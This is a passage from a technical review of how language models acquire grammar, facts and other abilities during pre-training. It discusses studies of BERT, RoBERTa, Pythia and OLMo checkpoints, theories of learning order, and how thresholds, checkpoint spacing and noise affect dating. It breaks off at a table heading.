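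The size of the effect is less certain. At both 100,000 and 300,000 updates, the BLiMP gap between ordinary and permanently penalized models is only about twice its standard error. All the models share one architecture, and each setting has only three seeds. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that other optimizer settings might eliminate the sudden changes.

The penalty may also affect more than syntactic attention. Grammatically related words are often adjacent, so penalizing attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. The penalized model relies on distant words, which would fit that explanation. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention. A useful control would penalize attention between the same number of word pairs, the same distance apart but with no grammatical relation. If BLiMP accuracy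 fell just as much, the loss of local attention would be the more likely cause.

Another problem is that UAS did not correlate significantly with either loss or BLiMP accuracy across the 25 finished MultiBERTs seeds that Chen and colleagues examined. This result is compatible with a causal role for syntactic attention if a model needs only a certain amount of it and all 25 have enough. In the model that received the permanent reward, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before UAS had levelled off, which also suggests that a moderate level is sufficient.

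The experiments also don't separate training time from the amount of text. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) found that syntactic heads in BERT emerge as the training set grows. The structure onset could therefore depend on the amount of text processed as well as the number of updates.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found another lasting effect of specialized heads. As pre-training proceeds, a language model's predictions first become a better guide to human reading behaviour, then stop improving or get worse. Based on their experiments, Aoyama and Wilcox attribute the turning point to the rapid emergence of specialized heads, which changes how the model learns from then on. The heads' attention patterns don't themselves worsen the fit to reading behaviour.

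Changes for individual kinds of agreement are often confined to a few attention heads. Muckatira and colleagues measured attention from the word that must agree to the word that determines its form as small Llama-style models learned to handle new phrases. This attention grew most in an early layer for determiners and nouns, and in later layers for subjects and verbs. Averaging attention across the network would hide much of this growth. The researchers didn't block the heads to test whether agreement would still develop.

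### Tracking features with crosscoders

Chen and colleagues chose the structure to measure in advance. A crosscoder instead searches for features without a list of grammatical categories. It is a small network trained to describe the hidden states of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. For a token *x*, it approximates the state *a* at checkpoint *c* as

$$a^{c}(x) \approx b^{c} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\,c}$$

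Here *fᵢ*(*x*) is how active feature *i* is on the token, *dᵢᶜ* is the direction that represents the feature at checkpoint *c*, and *bᶜ* is a constant. Training allows only a few features to be active at once, which tends to give each one a recognizable meaning. One might respond to plural nouns. A feature's activity is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction for it. If an early checkpoint doesn't represent plural nouns, training shrinks the feature's direction at that checkpoint almost to zero, so the direction's length across checkpoints shows when the feature is learned.

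Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They checked the method by training a linear probe for each feature at each checkpoint. Probe error tended to be lower when the feature's direction was longer (average correlation −0.87), so length is a reasonable measure of how easy a feature is to read.

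Some features were already present in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around 1,000 updates, or roughly 2 billion tokens. *Crosscoding Through Time* showed that Pythia-1B was still improving at subject-verb agreement at that point.

Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between 1,000 and 5,000 updates. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the passage, mostly appeared between 10,000 and 100,000 updates, as did features tied to a particular kind of context. Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

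The pattern was very similar for two other seeds of the smaller Pythia and for a GPT-2 model. These are all left-to-right models, so the timing may differ in BERT or RoBERTa.

### Which features a model uses for agreement

A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. To test for an effect, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model must prefer "are" to "is", and estimated how much each feature contributed to that preference. Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. Randomly chosen features had far less effect.

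The features that detect plural nouns appeared first, followed by those that mark phrases like "near the desk" or the end of such a phrase. This order makes sense, since a model can choose the verb in "The teachers are" without tracking a phrase between the noun and the verb.

*Crosscoding Through Time*, by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, examines how the features behind agreement change after accuracy levels off. The team estimated each feature's indirect effect, IE, which is how much the preference for the right verb would change if the feature were set to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

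$$\text{RelIE}_i^{\,c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{\,c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_i^{\,c'}|}$$

A share near 1 means the feature affects agreement almost only at that checkpoint. The table shows some features for Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
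| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and word pieces. Later, more of the important features covered whole grammatical classes. Much of this change came after 4 billion tokens, when BLiMP accuracy was already stable, so the way a model gets its answers can change even when its accuracy doesn't.

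In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some features also came to respond to more languages. After 6 billion tokens, one feature for main verbs responded only to English. By 341 billion tokens, the features most important for agreement overlapped more between languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet. Much of the overlap with Hindi came from features for punctuation.

To check the RelIE scores, the team removed the ten most important features for each agreement task one at a time. The measured effects matched the scores closely, with average rank correlations of about 0.95 for both Pythia and OLMo. Scores based on the length of a feature's direction matched less well, at 0.79 and 0.84, so length is a better guide to when a feature exists than to when the model uses it.

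RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that pushes the model towards the wrong verb counts as much as one that helps. The crosscoder may also have missed some late features, because it describes the last checkpoint least accurately. Replacing the real hidden states with its approximations raised the loss by 0.54 at that checkpoint, compared with 0.03 at 1 billion tokens. The authors labelled the features themselves, without seeing the RelIE scores, and could not interpret all of them.

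Removing a feature from a saved checkpoint shows whether that checkpoint uses it, but not whether the model needed the feature earlier to learn something else. Testing that would require blocking the plural-noun features during training and checking whether the features for intervening phrases still formed, much as Chen and colleagues did with attention. Neither crosscoder study included this experiment.

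A component's role in the finished model may also be a poor guide to its role earlier in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces an attention head that stops the finished model from repeating a name. In a model with 160 million parameters, the head gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention at the checkpoint where the model did worst, and 85% a thousand updates later.

### Sudden changes behind a smooth loss curve

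The steep fall in BERT's loss made it easy to choose which part of training to examine. Most loss curves are smooth, but a smooth curve can hide sudden changes. If a hundred skills each appear abruptly at different times, the average loss across them falls gradually.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such changes by splitting the loss in two ways. They follow each predicted token separately, and they divide each change in its loss among different directions of movement in the model's parameters. To a first approximation, the change for an example *x* between two checkpoints is

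$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Each *b* is a direction in parameter space. The first factor is how strongly movement in that direction affects the loss on this example, and the second is how far training moved the parameters in that direction. The method, called POLCA, adds a correction for curvature and uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. It then groups tokens whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

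The team first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers, a task that involves the known skill of carrying a 1 to the next digit. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly reflected digit position, and at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved carrying. With POLCA, one group reached 97%. However, POLCA had more chances to produce such a group because it made a separate grouping for each of up to 50 directions, and even random directions produced a group with 90%.

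The choice of direction mattered more for late changes. Using the same break formula as Chen and colleagues, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that the break came after the average loss had flattened in 36% of groups with POLCA's directions, 3% with random directions and none with ordinary loss curves.

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that shared a simple pattern of word classes. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the opening clause of a sentence. The loss for this group fell suddenly along one direction, but its ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

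It is less clear that such a fall marks when the model acquires an ability. A token's loss can drop along one direction and rise along another, leaving the prediction no better. For each direction, the team also discarded the tokens whose loss rose overall along that direction, on average just over half of them, so the remaining groups were bound to show improvement, though not necessarily a sudden one. They did not block any of these changes during training. Both models have only three layers, and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints and a lot of computation, so it is hard to apply to a model the size of RoBERTa.

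Useful features can also form before the loss falls. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, presented in January 2026, reports that models learned intermediate steps of a calculation while their loss on the task was still flat. Removing these features individually damaged performance, so the models depended on them. A timeline based on loss alone would date the start of this learning too late.

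## Theories of why some abilities come first

The simplest explanation for why models learn grammar early is that grammatical patterns are common. Almost every English sentence contains an example of agreement, while most individual facts appear rarely. Other theories hold that the order depends on how complex a pattern is, how strong it is statistically, or which earlier skills it builds on. All of these explanations can account for models learning grammar before facts, so the RoBERTa timelines are not evidence for one over the others.

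### Frequent words and short contexts

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) measured how strongly a word's frequency determines when a model learns it. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and two LSTMs for a million updates each and tracked 611 words from a questionnaire on children's vocabulary. At about 200 points in training, they averaged each word's surprisal (−log₂ of the probability the model gave it) over up to 512 unseen passages. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached for that word.

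Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned words, compared with about 1% in children. The first words the models learned included "a", "and" and "of", and the last included "giraffe", "pancake" and "popsicle".

The measure produces part of this effect. In one LSTM, the surprisal of "for" was 14.9 bits under random guessing and 4.4 bits at best, so the halfway mark was about 9.7 bits. A model that predicted words only from their overall frequency would pass that mark for any word making up more than one in 800 tokens, as "for" easily does. A frequent word can therefore count as learned before the model can predict where it belongs. Still, more frequent words also came earlier when Chang and Bergen set the mark at 90% of the way from random guessing to the best surprisal, which "for" could not reach on frequency alone.

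The evidence on distance is weaker. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. For each token in a test set, they found the shortest context that gave 90% of the model's full-context performance. On average, the model learned tokens later if they needed more context or were rarer. But rare words may also need more context, and the team analyzed the two properties separately, so the effect of context length may partly reflect rarity. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) followed a million tokens through five training runs and accounted for the target token. With that adjustment, tokens in shorter and more common contexts were learned only marginally faster.

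The same problem affects grammar tests, because long-distance dependencies are rarer than agreement as well as longer.

### Simple statistics first

A second theory is that models match the simplest statistics of their training text before the more complex ones. Chang and Bergen found that all four of their models' predictions first approached word frequencies, then the probabilities of word pairs, and then moved away from both. An LSTM's predictions for the rare word "lollipop" at first became worse than random guessing. BERT went through the same stages, although it starts training with no information about which positions in a sentence are adjacent.

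Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this to 1,418 checkpoints of left-to-right models, including some that were not transformers, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared each model's word probabilities with those of *n*-gram models. The correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for two-word sequences, and so on up to five words.

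They then predicted each model's output from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. They identified three phases:

- The influence of word frequency rises sharply, along with that of similarity.
- The influence of frequency falls while that of 5-gram probability rises.
- The changes slow down and the influences level off.

The three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance at the peak of the first phase, when the models did little more than follow word frequency. Later in training, that share fell to somewhat above half in the largest models. These models also moved furthest from word frequency and began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the third phase.

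The amount of text did not determine when the phases began. Models trained on about half a million tokens per update generally entered the phases after fewer updates than the Pythia models, which trained on two million. If the timing depended on how many times a model had encountered each pattern, the models with smaller batches should have needed more updates. However, the models also differed in their training texts and settings.

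A correlation with 5-gram probabilities is weak evidence that a model relies on short sequences, since any good model of English will partly agree with those probabilities. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated random text that matched Pythia's training data only in its word frequencies or word-pair frequencies, and measured the Pythia models' loss on it. A model that relies on word pairs should do better on the word-pair text than one that relies on whole sentences making sense.

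Loss on the word-frequency text reached its first low point before loss on the word-pair text did, both between about 64 and 256 updates (130 to 540 million tokens). Both losses then rose until about 1,024 updates, which overlaps with the period when Pythia-1B learned subject-verb agreement. Changing the seed or lengthening the learning-rate warm-up had little consistent effect on the shape of the curves. Loss later fell again in the larger models, apparently because they had learned to pick up the random text's statistics from the passage itself.

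Belrose and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this order. They expand the average loss around the average input μ:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = \sum_{\alpha} \frac{(\partial^{\alpha} L)(\mu)}{\alpha!}\; \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Here *x* is the text coded as zeros and ones, and α specifies which entries to multiply together. For text, the averages on the right reduce to the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. Dividing by α! shrinks the higher-order terms, so a new network's loss should depend mostly on the simplest statistics. The team then supposes that the other terms become important in order as training proceeds. This is an intuition, because they do not derive how training changes the derivatives.

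*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a masked model. It ranks patterns by how many tokens interact. In "The cats annoy Tim", the word "cats" makes "annoy" more likely largely by itself, which is a two-token interaction. In "He was ____ fast, he was very slow", the model has to combine "fast" and "slow" to predict "not", so at least three tokens interact.

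The team built text generators from layers of simplified attention. A generator with *n* layers can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, so one, two and three layers allow interactions among up to two, three and five tokens. They used the generators to produce artificial versions of WikiText-103, then tested a small BERT-like model on them while it trained on the real text. The model's loss was similar on all the versions for about 20 epochs. After about 60 epochs, it stopped falling on the versions with only low-order interactions but kept falling on those with high-order interactions.

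The number of tokens that must interact could help explain why RoBERTa made so little progress on reasoning tests, but it explains the learning of facts less well. To complete "Dante was born in ____", a model needs little more than "Dante" and "born", whereas limits on question formation involve the structure of a whole sentence. If abilities that involve fewer interacting tokens came first, models would learn many facts before these limits. They generally learn the facts later, which frequency explains better.

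### A network in which the order can be calculated

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives exact learning times for a much simpler network, which has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, and learns by gradient descent on squared error. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the relation between inputs and outputs splits into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*. A pattern is strong if it accounts for much of the training data. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), for example, the difference between animals and plants is a stronger pattern than the difference between birds and fish.

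Let *a* and *b* be the weights that represent one pattern in the first and second layers. Training has to bring their product, *u* = *ab*, up to *s*. The weights change according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab)$$

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, so learning is slow while both are small. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the product follows

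$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

Integrating from the starting value *u*₀ to *s*/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half the pattern:

$$t_{1/2} = \int_{u_0}^{s/2}\frac{\tau\,du}{2u(s-u)} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

With *u*₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about 0.75τ, and a pattern of strength 1 does so at about 2.30τ. When the strong pattern is at half its final value, the weak one is at 4% of its own. Training acts on both patterns from the first update and neither depends on the other, but on a plot the network would seem to finish learning one before starting the other.

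This result requires more than one layer of weights. With a single layer that starts at zero, the equation is τ *du*/*dt* = *s* − *u*, and every pattern is half learned at time 0.69τ, whatever its strength. The balance of the training signal also affects when patterns are learned. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same mathematics to a simplified model of next-word prediction. In one example where some outputs were more common than others, reweighting the loss made the model learn all the patterns at the same time.

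These times do not carry over to RoBERTa. Transformers have nonlinear layers and attention, and they train on the log probability of the right word instead of squared error. Their inputs are correlated, and some words are far more common than others. Transformers also usually train with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the updates to each parameter and may reduce the advantage of strong patterns. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a small nonlinear network, but expected the similarity to depend on the task.

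The exact solution also assumes starting weights that keep the patterns from affecting each other, so it cannot represent a case in which a model needs grammar to learn a fact. It does show that learning in stages can arise without that dependence.

### Many sudden gains in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden gains into a theory of learning order. They assume that knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, which a model either has or lacks. The most useful units come first, and their frequencies of use follow a power law:

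$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of predictions that use the *k*-th unit, and *L*ₙ is the loss once the model has learned the first *n* units. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the *k*-th unit takes *k*^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first. With α = 0.4, the tenth unit takes about 25 times as long and the hundredth about 630 times as long.

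"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested the theory that networks learn separate skills in order of how often they are useful, using an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Since the subtasks were independent and equally complex, little besides frequency could determine the order.

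Language fits the theory less well. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if predicting those tokens takes several units. The team concedes that gradual learning may be a simpler explanation, and that the theory's riskiest assumption is probably that learning is discrete. They also grouped 10,000 predictions by the parameters involved to estimate how often the smallest Pythia used each skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

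Wang and colleagues later followed tokens through single training runs, which gives more direct evidence about learning order. They described each token's loss with an S-shaped curve that has one main drop, and the average of these curves closely matched the actual validation loss. The match is partly a result of fitting the curves to the same losses. A wide enough S-shaped curve can also describe a gradual fall.

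Other theories keep the idea of units but change how a model learns them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn units gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls over training steps. The paper proposes the Domino model instead. Under some optimizers, the time this model takes to reach a skill grows only in proportion to the skill's place in the order, so reaching the hundredth skill takes 100 times as long as reaching the first.

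Michaud and colleagues treat the units as independent, though they suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes such a hierarchy, in which models learn complex skills after the simpler skills they are composed of.

### Separating frequency from dependence

Facts may come late because each one is rare, if frequency decides the order, or because they depend on grammar and the model must first work out who did what in a sentence. The order alone fits both explanations. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) similarly argues that differences in frequency could produce the order in which models acquire sentence constructions, so the order cannot by itself support theories based on complexity.

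Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of length and frequency by training a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths. The model learned the short expressions first even when every length was equally common. They trained another model on data in which short expressions were much more common. The two models learned nearly 6,000 test items in very similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87.

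However, making the lengths equally common does not fully control for frequency. There are far fewer distinct short expressions than long ones, so each short one can recur more often. Long expressions are also more complex and made up of shorter ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of dependence on shorter expressions.

In another experiment, the team resumed training at different points and added examples from one difficulty level at a time. Extra examples helped most when the model would normally have learned them at around that point. Those it would normally have learned much later made little difference over the next 10,000 updates, possibly because the model lacked the skills they required. The result doesn't establish this, because extra training on a weak pattern also has little visible effect at first in the linear network, where no pattern depends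 on another.

A better test would add invented facts to RoBERTa's training text and vary their frequency separately from the grammar needed to understand them. Some facts could appear only in passive sentences, such as "Jon Vesk was taught by Mira Tolland", with enough variation in wording that the model can't rely on a memorized sequence. Researchers could remove passives from the rest of the text until halfway through training and test the facts with sentence pairs like BLiMP's.

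| Each invented fact appears | Passives elsewhere in the text | If frequency decides | If the facts depend on grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| rarely | from the start | learned late | learned late |
| often | from the start | learned early | learned after the passive |
| often | only from halfway | learned early | learned after halfway |

The last row is decisive. The researcher would have to use few enough invented facts that they did not teach the model the passive by themselves, and could check this by testing the model on passives about other people. Facts stated in active sentences would serve as a control, since removing passives elsewhere should not delay the model's learning of them.

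Experiments support frequency as one cause. Renduchintala and Bhatia improved a GPT-2 model's scores on most of its weakest grammar test sets by adding relevant examples to its training text. The evidence that later abilities depend on earlier ones is more limited. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, BERT learned a competing strategy and its GLUE scores largely recovered, so a model may be able to learn some later abilities in another way.

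## How far the order depends on the model and the measure

Ten language models that differed in size, training text and design learned a set of simple tasks in much the same order when "learned" meant reaching a fixed score. The orders agreed much less when it meant reaching a given share of each model's own best score, which is how Liu and colleagues dated RoBERTa's abilities. Dates also depend on the score that guessing would get on each test, which checkpoints exist and how noisy the scores are, so the broad order is better supported than any single date.

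### The same tasks in ten models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string, changing "child" to "children", translating "hello" into French and naming a country's capital. The composite tasks chain such steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The model has to give exactly the right answer.

All ten models are left-to-right, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Four belong to the Pythia family, three to OLMo-2, one to OLMo-3 and two to the LLM360 project. The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%.

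Copying and simple pronoun questions came first, then switching between capital and small letters, word forms such as plurals, translation, and finally a range of harder tasks. This order partly addresses a weakness in the RoBERTa evidence, where the tests of grammar and facts had different formats. The plural and translation tasks share a format, and guessing scores practically zero on both. Frequency could still explain the order, because one plural rule covers thousands of nouns, while a model must learn most translations separately.

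To compare two models, the team ranked the tasks by date for each model and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the 45 pairs of models, with a mean of 0.81. The lowest value was between the 410-million-parameter Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

Shared failures account for some of this agreement. Tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place, and accuracy usually stayed at zero on composite tasks that involve reversing a word. Twelve of the 91 tasks require the model to write a word backwards. If two models failed all 12 and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, the correlation between their orders would still average about 0.34. Leaving out tasks that neither model learned would give a fairer figure.

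Composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. The paper does not explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. The paper's example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so the simple task may have been harder.

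Even if simple skills always passed the 80% mark before composite ones, that would be weak evidence that models build the composite skills out of the simpler ones. Suppose a composite skill has two steps, and a model gets each step right 85% of the time, independently. It gets both right about 72% of the time, because the probabilities multiply, so the composite passes the 80% mark later than its parts regardless of what the model learned first.

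The researchers also predicted the learning curves of 26 composite tasks from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points. Knowing when a model learns the parts of a composite task is therefore not enough to predict how its accuracy on the whole task will develop.

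### Absolute and relative thresholds

The study's appendix repeats the comparison for nine of the models, which make 36 pairs, under four definitions of when a task emerges.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
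| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Relative thresholds give lower agreement because they set different standards for strong and weak models. Suppose a weak model's accuracy on translation levels off at 10%, while a strong model's reaches 90%. A threshold of half the best score is then 5% for the weak model and 45% for the strong one, so the weak model may reach its threshold first even though it never learns to translate.

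The individual pairs fit this explanation. Between the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.91 with an absolute threshold of 50% and 0.87 with a relative threshold of half of each model's best score. Between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, it was 0.72 with the absolute threshold and 0.09 with the relative one. A model always reaches a relative threshold, because its own best score exceeds it, although the study suggests that a strong model may never do so.

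Tasks that the models fail also widen the gap between the two sets of correlations. An absolute threshold ties these tasks for last place, which raises the correlation. Under a relative threshold, a model whose best score is 4% counts as having learned the task when it first reaches 2%, which may happen largely by chance. The true agreement between models on when they learn these tasks probably lies between the two sets of figures.

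An absolute threshold is better for comparing several models on the same test. A relative threshold shows when a model has nearly finished improving during a training run, but it distorts comparisons between different tests, even for a single model.

### One learning curve, three dates

The distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose a model learns three tests at exactly the same speed, and each score follows

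$$s(t) = F + (M-F)\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where *F* is the score before training, *M* is the best score and τ sets the speed. After a time τ, the model has made 63% of its gains on every test. Setting *s*(*t*) equal to a share *x* of the best score gives the date:

$$t_x = \tau\,\ln\frac{M-F}{(1-x)\,M}$$

For Learning Progress-97%, *x* is 0.97.

| Invented test | Start | Best | 97% mark | Share of the gain needed | Date |
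|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling words | 90% | 97% | 94.1% | 58% | 0.88τ |
| Choosing between two sentences | 50% | 80% | 77.6% | 92% | 2.53τ |
| Filling in a fact | 0% | 30% | 29.1% | 97% | 3.51τ |

The dates differ by a factor of four, although the model learned everything at the same speed. If τ were about 142,000 updates, the model would reach the threshold for the sentence test at 360,000 updates and for the fact test at 500,000. These figures match RoBERTa's date for BLiMP and the lower limit for most of its fact and commonsense tests in the run by Liu and colleagues, so the threshold alone could produce a delay of that size.

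Zhang and colleagues' scale runs from the untrained score to the estimated maximum. On this scale, all three invented tests reach 97% at the same time, 3.51τ, yet RoBERTa models still learned grammar before facts. An absolute threshold would not solve the problem, because at 75% correct a model would pass the labelling test before training, pass the sentence test at 1.79τ, and never pass the fact test.

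The 97% date also depends on the length of the run. If training stopped at 2τ, the best score on the fact test would be 25.9% instead of 30%, and the 97% date would move from 3.51τ to 1.82τ. A short run can make an ability look early because it ends before the model has finished learning.

### Updates, tokens and loss

Two studies that agree when training time is measured in updates can disagree when it is measured in tokens. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) probed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on seven linguistic tasks. Both the F1 scores and the codelengths began to improve at around 1,000 updates and had mostly levelled off by 10,000. The paper notes that these phases come at the same time as in BERT.

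They do when measured in updates, but 10,000 updates come to about 20 billion tokens for Pythia and far fewer for BERT. The BERT figure is uncertain. One count gives 133 million tokens for the first 10,000 updates and 27 billion for the whole run. But Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), who trained the original runs, list batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens in *The MultiBERTs*, or up to 131,000 tokens per update. That would make 1.3 billion tokens for the first 10,000 updates and about 260 billion for the whole run. Even then, Pythia would have processed some 15 times as much text as BERT by the same update.

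Updates and tokens suit different purposes. Updates more closely track the learning-rate schedule and the number of times the parameters have changed, while tokens measure how much text the model has processed. In the Pythia runs, the directions that the probes used changed fastest at about update 2,000, when the learning-rate warm-up ended, so part of the timing may reflect the schedule.

Measuring progress by loss lets researchers compare models that learn at different speeds, as Choshen and colleagues did with models of equal perplexity. But late learning falls within a narrow range of loss. Between the best model trained on a billion words and RoBERTa-base, perplexity fell only from 3.84 to 3.41, yet performance on most of the SuperGLUE tasks improved fastest in that interval.

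The scale of the time axis can also change how a curve looks. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 updates is as wide as the stretch from 10,000 to 100,000, although in a Pythia run of 143,000 updates the first is 6% of training and the second is 63%. A linear axis can make a gradual early rise look like a sudden step, and a logarithmic axis can make a long, slow improvement late in training look brief.

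### Checkpoints that begin too late

If a model has already passed the threshold at its first checkpoint, it could have done so at any earlier point in training. The public MultiBERTs checkpoints start at update 20,000, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had to add earlier ones. Pythia's checkpoints are well suited to studying early learning because they cover updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth update.

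Closely spaced checkpoints help only if researchers use them. The implicit-curriculum study's roughly 20 checkpoints per model cover 300 billion to a trillion tokens, so they are on average at least 15 billion tokens apart. Pythia-1B was already above 90% on subject-verb agreement by 4 billion tokens. The study therefore gives little evidence about the order in which models learn basic grammar. Wide spacing also produces ties, where a composite task and its part emerge at the same checkpoint, and the study counts these as the correct order.

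### Smoothing and all-or-nothing scores

Liu and colleagues smooth their plots, but not their Learning Progress values, by averaging each new score with the previous plotted value. If a score jumped from 0 to 80% at one checkpoint, the plotted values would be 40%, 60%, 70%, 75% and so on. The plot would take five checkpoints to reach 97% of the new level. With checkpoints every 20,000 updates, that is 100,000 updates, or a tenth of the RoBERTa run. Smoothing can also hide brief drops.

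The type of score matters more. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because researchers use all-or-nothing scores, while continuous scores rise smoothly. The same effect applies during training. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy climbs from 3% to 59%.

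Longer answers therefore reach an absolute threshold later. Suppose *p* follows the curve above, from 0 to 1. A one-token answer passes 80% at 1.61τ, while a five-token answer doesn't pass it until *p* reaches 0.956, at 3.13τ. This could affect the implicit-curriculum study, where some answers are single letters and others are whole words or random strings.

Some changes are still sudden when measured with continuous scores, as Chen and colleagues found for BERT's jump on BLiMP. But continuous scores can keep rising after the model's answers have stopped changing. A model that gives the right word twice the probability of the wrong one already gets the pair right, and raising that ratio to thirty to one doesn't improve its accuracy. Reporting both accuracy and a continuous score would distinguish growing confidence from new correct answers.

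### Noise between checkpoints

BLiMP scores can vary enough between checkpoints to reverse a conclusion. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences helps a model learn language. It compared models with and without the warm-up in 12 combinations of model size and training text.

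For each combination, the effect on BLiMP was calculated at the last checkpoint and as an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. The two estimates had opposite signs in six of the 12 cases and differed by 1.5 points on average. In one case, a gain of 2.93 points at the last checkpoint became a loss of 0.28 in the average. For the average of ten other benchmarks, the two estimates never had opposite signs and differed by only 0.54 points.

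A longer run with 3 billion parameters varied even more.

| Tokens processed | Effect of the warm-up on BLiMP, in points |
|---|---|
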